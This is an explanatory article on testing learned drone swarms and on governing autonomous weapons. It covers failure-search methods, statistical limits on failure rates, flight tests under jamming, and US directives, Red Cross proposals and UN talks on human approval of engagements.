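| Four agents cover landmarks, shared network | 5.0% | 7.0% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
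| Three agents cover landmarks, shared network | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Knight and wizard fight zombies, shared network | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

In the first task, genetic search with the DisQ filter found 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. However, agents can all make the same wrong prediction, and with three agents covering landmarks, the filter made genetic search much worse.

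No method helped much in the zombie game, where starting positions explain only 0.4 per cent of the variation in reward. A search helps only if it varies something that affects the outcome. For a drone swarm, that might be the timing of a gust or a lost signal as well as the starting positions. DisQ needs a separate value estimate from each agent, so it does not suit MAPPO teams, which normally share a critic.

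Other tools learn from past failures. INDAGO, for example, uses the training record to predict which situations will make an agent fail, and *FairTest* (2026) reports that it found 50 per cent more failures than earlier methods. But an agent may have learned to handle situations where it failed early in training, so *DreamTest* (2026) reruns these cases on the finished agent and counts only new failures. Yao and colleagues used search to find the spoofing collisions described earlier. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) lists drone-testing competitions in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

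A search for failures gives engineers cases to study and repair, but it does not measure how often a team fails in ordinary use. A team that fails in 22.7 per cent of deliberately difficult starts could still fail very rarely in normal operation. A search that finds no failures may have missed the conditions that cause them.

### How much a clean record proves

Random runs are better for estimating a failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the upper limit on $p$ with 95 per cent confidence:

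$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Independent runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

*Physical AI* (2026) uses the same formula for robot trials. By that formula, the five clean flights with LiDAR described earlier rule out very little. Even 1,000 clean runs may not be enough for aircraft, because they are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a company that makes 100 flights a day would have a failure about every three days.

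A single failure in 1,000 runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.47 per cent. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates the exact limit for any number of failures at a stated noise level, and approves a policy only if the limit is below a threshold the operator chooses. With a 5 per cent threshold, 59 runs without a failure are enough to approve a policy with 95 per cent confidence, even though it might fail almost one run in twenty.

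*Physical AI* calculates that reliably distinguishing a policy with a 60 per cent success rate from one with a 70 per cent rate takes about 356 independent runs of each.

The runs also have to be independent. Suppose engineers make 1,000 runs by repeating ten obstacle layouts 100 times each. If the layout alone decides the result, they have only ten independent tests, and the upper limit is 26 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. Likewise, one flight by 1,000 drones is only one test of how they handle wind, because they all fly in the same wind.

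Even a large independent sample covers only conditions like those in the test. If 1 per cent of real flights encounter a jammer and half of those fail, jamming adds 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate. Tests without jammers would miss this increase, which is larger than the upper limit on the failure rate calculated from 1,000 runs without a failure.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows this effect in a warning system for a robot that could start in either half of a room. When the data included starts in both halves, the system missed about 5 per cent of dangers, even if the mix of starts later changed. When the data left out one half, the system missed many more dangers as starts there became common. Testers therefore need to include each problem in their data, but they may not need to know exactly how often it will occur.

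A failure rate measured in random tests does not hold against an adaptive opponent. Suppose a team fails in one situation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 random runs has about a 90 per cent chance of missing that situation. An opponent who finds it and can recreate it will make the team fail in every encounter. Attackers beat the superhuman Go programs in much the same way.

Developers can test a learned system by having a separate group train new attackers against it, as in the Go experiments, but they cannot infer from a failed attack how likely the next one is to fail.

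### From simulation to flight under jamming

Simulation makes thousands of runs affordable, but the simulator may be wrong. Engineers can replace its parts with real ones in stages:

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The policy's software | Bad decisions and rare combinations of events |
| Hardware in the loop | The flight computer, with simulated sensor readings | Slow calculations and software crashes |
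| Flight in clear conditions | The aircraft, its sensors and the air | Wind, vibration and inaccurate sensor models |
| Flight under jamming | The loss of signals as well | Whether the drone detects the loss and its fallback works |

Hardware-in-the-loop testing matters most when timing is tight. In the earlier example of a drone with a motor fault, even a short delay on the real computer could make the monitor useless.

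Real flights can also improve the simulations. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes Surrealist, a tool that rebuilds a recorded drone flight in simulation and then searches for obstacle layouts that make it harder. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones to estimate real performance. If the simulated success rate is 10 percentage points higher than the real one in situations tested both ways, engineers can lower the simulator's other results by about as much. Any uncertainty in the success rate measured in real flights carries over to this correction.

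Tests under jamming often expose problems unrelated to jamming. In June 2025, the US Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, invited five companies to test drones and radios in Alaska. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reports that this was the first flight outside a laboratory for most of them. Several systems struggled at first to follow their routes, partly because of jamming and partly because the technology was immature.

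Defense News' *Jammed and confused* (2025) reports that one drone repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and eventually hit a hill. An official said the data had to be analysed before the poor results could be explained. The jamming equipment was often ineffective, according to SAN's *Pentagon overhauls drone policy after Alaska test failures*, so a drone that completed its route might have resisted the jamming or never been jammed.

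Such tests are hard to arrange. Albon notes that most small companies lack access to suitable ranges, and that tests interfering with GPS or communications need official approval. Roth (2025) reports in *11th Airborne Division Conducts Groundbreaking UAS Experimentation in Alaska* that an army division there later brought electronic-warfare soldiers and drone suppliers together for another exercise.

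More recent trials have been harder. L3Harris (2026), a US defence company, describes a simulated test in February 2026 followed by a flight on a live range, in which an autonomous aircraft detected electromagnetic threats and rerouted the aircraft behind it. Moving from simulation to live flight is sensible, but one successful flight would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent.

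Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* reports that the second round of the Gauntlet, a US military competition between drone suppliers, added continuous electronic interference. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukrainian producer that neutralized more than 7,000 drones over 100 square kilometers* that a Ukrainian company played the enemy. An outside opponent can be a better test than a fixed script if it is free to change its behaviour between flights.

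The War Department said each company brought 20 drones to the qualifying event. Even if all 20 had flown once without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would have been 13.9 per cent. The department later planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). The competition is also weak evidence about learned teams because its first round tested first-person-view drones, which a person steers through an onboard camera.

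### What a test report should state

US Africa Command recently tested a drone-based defence against a lone drone and a coordinated group. The command said the system tracked the threats and reacted faster than before, but DroneXL (2026) points out that the command released no confirmed number of interceptions. Without the numbers of attempts and failures, outsiders cannot estimate how reliable the system is.

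The table uses invented figures to show what a more useful report might contain.

| Vague claim | Useful statement |
|---|---|
| The swarm resists jamming | Onboard receivers recorded a complete loss of position in 60 of 80 flights, for 40 seconds on average |
| 98% of runs succeeded | 392 of 400 runs succeeded, across 80 layouts, and all eight failures came from two layouts |
| The team tolerates sensor errors | Separate results for random, computed and lasting errors, in one drone and in all of them |
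| No attack succeeded | A separate group trained attackers for 500 hours, with full access to the final policy |
| The swarm recovered safely | The drones regained their spacing within 12 seconds, but the crew took control in three flights |

An average can also hide the point where performance starts to collapse. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which tests robot arms, concentrates its runs near the conditions where success falls to 50 per cent. That threshold would be far too low for drones, but the same approach could find the wind speed or position error at which success drops below 99 per cent. Engineers could then set operating limits well below that value.

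The report should also give the exact version of the policy, software and hardware, because an update can change how the team behaves. After an update, engineers should at least rerun every case that has ever caused a failure. They should also test new cases, because new attacks beat the repaired Go programs.

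## Limits on engagement and human approval

A drone team can pass every test of safe flight and still send an aircraft after the wrong object. The safety filters described earlier check distances and speeds. They would keep a patrol drone as far from an air ambulance as from an intruder, but they have no information about which one the drone should follow. This mistake may only waste time on an unarmed patrol, but it can kill someone if the engagement planner directs force. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, count a system that navigates perfectly but strikes the wrong target as an operational failure.

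The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, uses the term "unintended engagement" for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The main safeguards limit what a system may pursue, where and for how long, and require a person's approval. Many of these safeguards depend on the sensors and links whose failures are described earlier.

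### Restricting the targets

A rule that a team may pursue only certain objects works only as well as the team can recognise them. Suppose a defence system observes 1,000 aircraft in a month, of which 10 are hostile. Its software recognises 95 per cent of the hostile aircraft and mistakes 1 per cent of the others for hostile ones. On average it flags 9.5 hostile aircraft and 9.9 harmless ones, so just over half of its flags are wrong. In a test with equal numbers of hostile and harmless aircraft, only about 1 per cent of the same software's flags would be wrong.

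Some restrictions are easier for software to follow than others. In an August 2026 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommends restricting these weapons to "military objectives by nature" and banning those that target people directly. A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a house becomes a military objective only through its location or use. Software is more likely to recognise a tank in camera images than to work out who is using a house. But a decoy can look like a tank, and the crew of a real tank may be trying to surrender.

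### Limits on area and time

A limit on engagement, unlike a geofence, must also cover the object the drone pursues. The drone usually locates that object by adding a measured direction and distance to its own position, so an error in its own position shifts the apparent position of everything it observes. If the drone's estimate of its position is off by 60 metres towards the permitted area, a bus 40 metres outside the area appears to be 20 metres inside.

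A designer can allow for this by moving the boundary inwards. For a square area 400 metres across, a 60-metre margin on every side leaves a square 280 metres across, or 49 per cent of the original area. That margin covers the ordinary urban errors that Zongo and colleagues cite, but a deliberate false signal could cause a larger one, so enforcing the limit also requires an independent source of position.

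An approved area can become unsafe when people enter it, even if position data is perfect, so permission also needs a time limit. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a swarm sent to attack a specific formation of tanks that reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the commander's approval still covers a search for individual tanks.

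The possible search area grows with the square of the delay. A vehicle that moves at speed $v$ for a time $t$ can be anywhere within an area of

$$\pi (vt)^2.$$

A vehicle moving at up to 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 3 square kilometres 2 minutes after it was seen, and 314 square kilometres after 20 minutes. An approval based on a 20-minute-old observation may therefore cover many vehicles that the commander never considered. Under the directive, a particular formation counts as a "specific target group", but a general type of tank does not. A swarm that began to attack any tank of the right model would therefore be choosing its own targets.

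### Abort commands and expiring permission

An operator can stop an engagement with an abort command if it arrives in time. If each of 20 drones has an independent 95 per cent chance of receiving the command, the chance that all 20 receive it is only about 36 per cent. A jammer could block the command for the whole swarm.

With expiring permission, by contrast, the drone may engage only while it keeps receiving fresh permission, and it must stop when the last one expires. The designer must choose how long each permission lasts. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 100 metres in 5 seconds and 600 metres in 30. The shorter time gives bystanders more protection, but brief interference, accidental or deliberate, would interrupt the mission more often.

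Losing permission to engage disrupts a mission less if permission to fly is separate. A drone whose permission to engage has expired can then keep its place and continue to observe, if its sensors still allow it to do so safely, and request permission again when the link returns. It needs a fallback mode, such as landing, only when flying becomes unsafe.

Permission can also expire when a drone's position estimate becomes too uncertain. This works for a lost signal, which the drone can usually detect, but it may not work for convincing false data. In Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani's experiments, such data hardly changed the drone's estimate of its uncertainty.

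### Human approval

The directive distinguishes weapon systems partly by who selects the target. This also determines what happens if the operator is too busy to respond.

| System | Who selects the target | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects a target or a specific group | The system has no target to engage |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The system, while an operator can intervene | The engagement goes ahead |
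| Autonomous without supervision | The system | The engagement goes ahead |

Approval helps if the operator has information that the software lacks or makes better use of the same information. Suppose the software picks the wrong object in 1 per cent of its requests, and an operator catches 90 per cent of those mistakes. Only 0.1 per cent of requests then lead to a wrong engagement. But if half the mistakes come from false data that the operator's screen also shows, the operator may catch none of those. The rate becomes

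$$0.5\% + 0.5\% \times 0.1 = 0.55\%,$$

so approval removes less than half of the errors. An image from a separate sensor would restore some of the benefit, though checking it takes time.

A swarm operator is likely to have too little time for each decision. Fink and Westlake present one person supervising several drones as a main advantage of coordinated autonomy. If 20 drones each send one request every two minutes, the operator has six seconds for each decision. An opponent can shorten that time with feints that generate more requests. Approving whole groups at once gives the operator more time per decision, but less time to check each object in the group.

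The design of the display also matters. The Docklands crew did not know that their screen showed a wind reading. An approval screen should therefore clearly show how old the data are, which sensors have failed and whether an independent source confirms the target. An operator given only a clear picture of the wrong object and a "yes" button would be responsible for a mistake without having a fair chance to prevent it.

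### What the US directive requires

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban these weapons, set a minimum time for a decision or require a second source of information. Just Security reports that in 2016 US diplomats described the standard as deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the situation.

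The directive is more specific about opponents: testing must provide enough confidence that a system will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". These are the right things to test in a learned team, since adaptive attackers found the weaknesses in the Go programs. But the directive does not state how hard testers must try or what failure rate is acceptable, and it leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to a senior official.

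Systems must also complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. A system that cannot must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before it continues. This rule protects people only if the system can detect that it has left the area, which false position data may prevent.

The Department of Defense's definition of failure explicitly covers jamming, spoofing and decoys. The department says that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets".

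Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before operational use. A modified system needs a new review if its algorithms or the expected countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Retraining a policy could therefore require a new review, depending on how officials judge the change.

One of the exceptions to this senior review covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only equipment as targets. The exception makes practical sense because there may be no time to approve each engagement, but it also leaves operators supervising these systems when they have the least time to notice a mistake.

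The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit such waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also noted that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency.

The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it may not cover an engagement planner that runs on a computer far from any armed drone, even if the planner decides what each drone pursues. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The planner's mistakes would then fall under the same review as the aircraft's.

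### Changes to the directive in 2025 and 2026

The department began using a second name, Department of War, under a September 2025 order (Congressional Research Service, 2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June 2026 that the directive was last updated in 2023, before the order.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out the aims, including faster adoption of AI and respect for the chain of command. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This standard is demanding for a learned policy because it covers situations that training and testing may have missed.

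The 90 days ended on 3 September. A search in early December found no published revision, though one may exist. Congress may also act. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The department could not change a law as easily as its own directive, but the phrase would be just as open to interpretation.

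### The Red Cross position and the UN talks

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes that states prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The prohibition would cover weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of breaking the laws of war, including unpredictable weapons and those that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, states would restrict the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

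The word "unpredictable" matters most for learned teams. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that it covers weapons whose operator cannot predict the outcome of using force, either because of their design or during use. The operator need not predict every turn a drone makes, but cannot predict the outcome if a new tactic could lead the team to attack something different. A treaty would still need a test for when a system counts as unpredictable.

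States have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. On 21 November 2026, its review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 member states instead told a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

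Accounts differ slightly on what blocked formal negotiations. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked them. JURIST attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including Russia and the United States. It says the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

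The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate negotiating mandate. The convention currently has no binding rules specific to autonomous weapons, although states agree that the general laws of war apply to them.

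### Demonstrated autonomy and promotion

Public accounts of autonomous weapons often confuse what a system can do, what its operators allow and what its maker advertises, so the details of each test matter. In September 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported that a Swedish drone selected a target and bombed it successfully in a test, but relied on a map drawn by a person.

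The strike showed that one drone could select and hit a target in that test's conditions. It is not evidence about a swarm, and one success is little evidence of how often the drone would choose a decoy or a civilian vehicle. Using a map also means that people make some of the judgments before the flight. The map may be out of date when the drone arrives, and a drone with a false position could apply it to the wrong place.

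The most detailed claims about Ukraine come from people with a commercial interest. Fink and Westlake write as developers of software from the company Swarmer, and they say the software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, many of them under electronic interference. They say it helps decide which drone should continue a mission, while the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision.

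If it is accurate, that figure is evidence of wide use. It is not a count of autonomous attacks, though, because "supported" could cover anything from navigation to coordinating a group. Judging the swarms' reliability would also require the number of drones per mission and the number of wrong targets. Fink and Westlake themselves warn that autonomy can speed up the consequences of bad information, and that there may be little chance to correct it once communications fail.

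Just Security describes two other cases from the war. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones had substantial autonomy. They could adjust their flight paths after losing contact and identify targets with onboard vision. In the second case, Ukrainian intelligence says the Russian V2U drone can find, select and attack targets without an operator. That account comes from an opponent in the war, and a reported ability is weaker evidence than a documented attack.

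Marketing can also overstate the autonomy in use. The US company Anduril advertised its Altius drones as supervised by an operator who could intervene. But according to Just Security, its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator had to make the final decision to engage or abort. The drones may have been capable of more autonomy than their operators allowed. An outsider would need the operating rules and flight records, as well as the product description, to know how much the software decided.

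### The case for limits and the case for bans

The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some other states argue that existing law is sufficient. Their practical case is strongest for defence against incoming aircraft over empty sea, because the area is small, the targets are machines and permission to engage can expire within minutes. Waiting for a person to approve every engagement could also lead to deaths.

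Supporters of wider use also expect better precision. The White House memorandum says AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. The ICRC answers that the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts have brought widespread devastation, though that devastation may have many causes besides autonomy. Neither document compares the harm from autonomous and human-directed attacks under similar conditions, which would be needed to settle the question.

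The failures of learned teams strengthen the case for banning some systems. An opponent can search for rare situations where a policy fails, and copies of that policy may repeat the mistake across a swarm. The ICRC argues that users of autonomous weapons probably will not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. A limit on engagement reduces that uncertainty only if it still works when the policy or its sensors fail.

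Some limits can meet that condition. A separate timer can end permission to engage even if the policy is badly wrong, and an independent position source can enforce a boundary. Neither can distinguish a soldier inside the boundary from a civilian or someone trying to surrender. If the software gets that wrong, the remaining protection is an operator with a better view and enough time to use it. Defenders of these weapons can fairly reply that soldiers make the same mistakes. To show that the software makes fewer of them, they would need error rates for both software and soldiers facing deliberate deception by an opponent.
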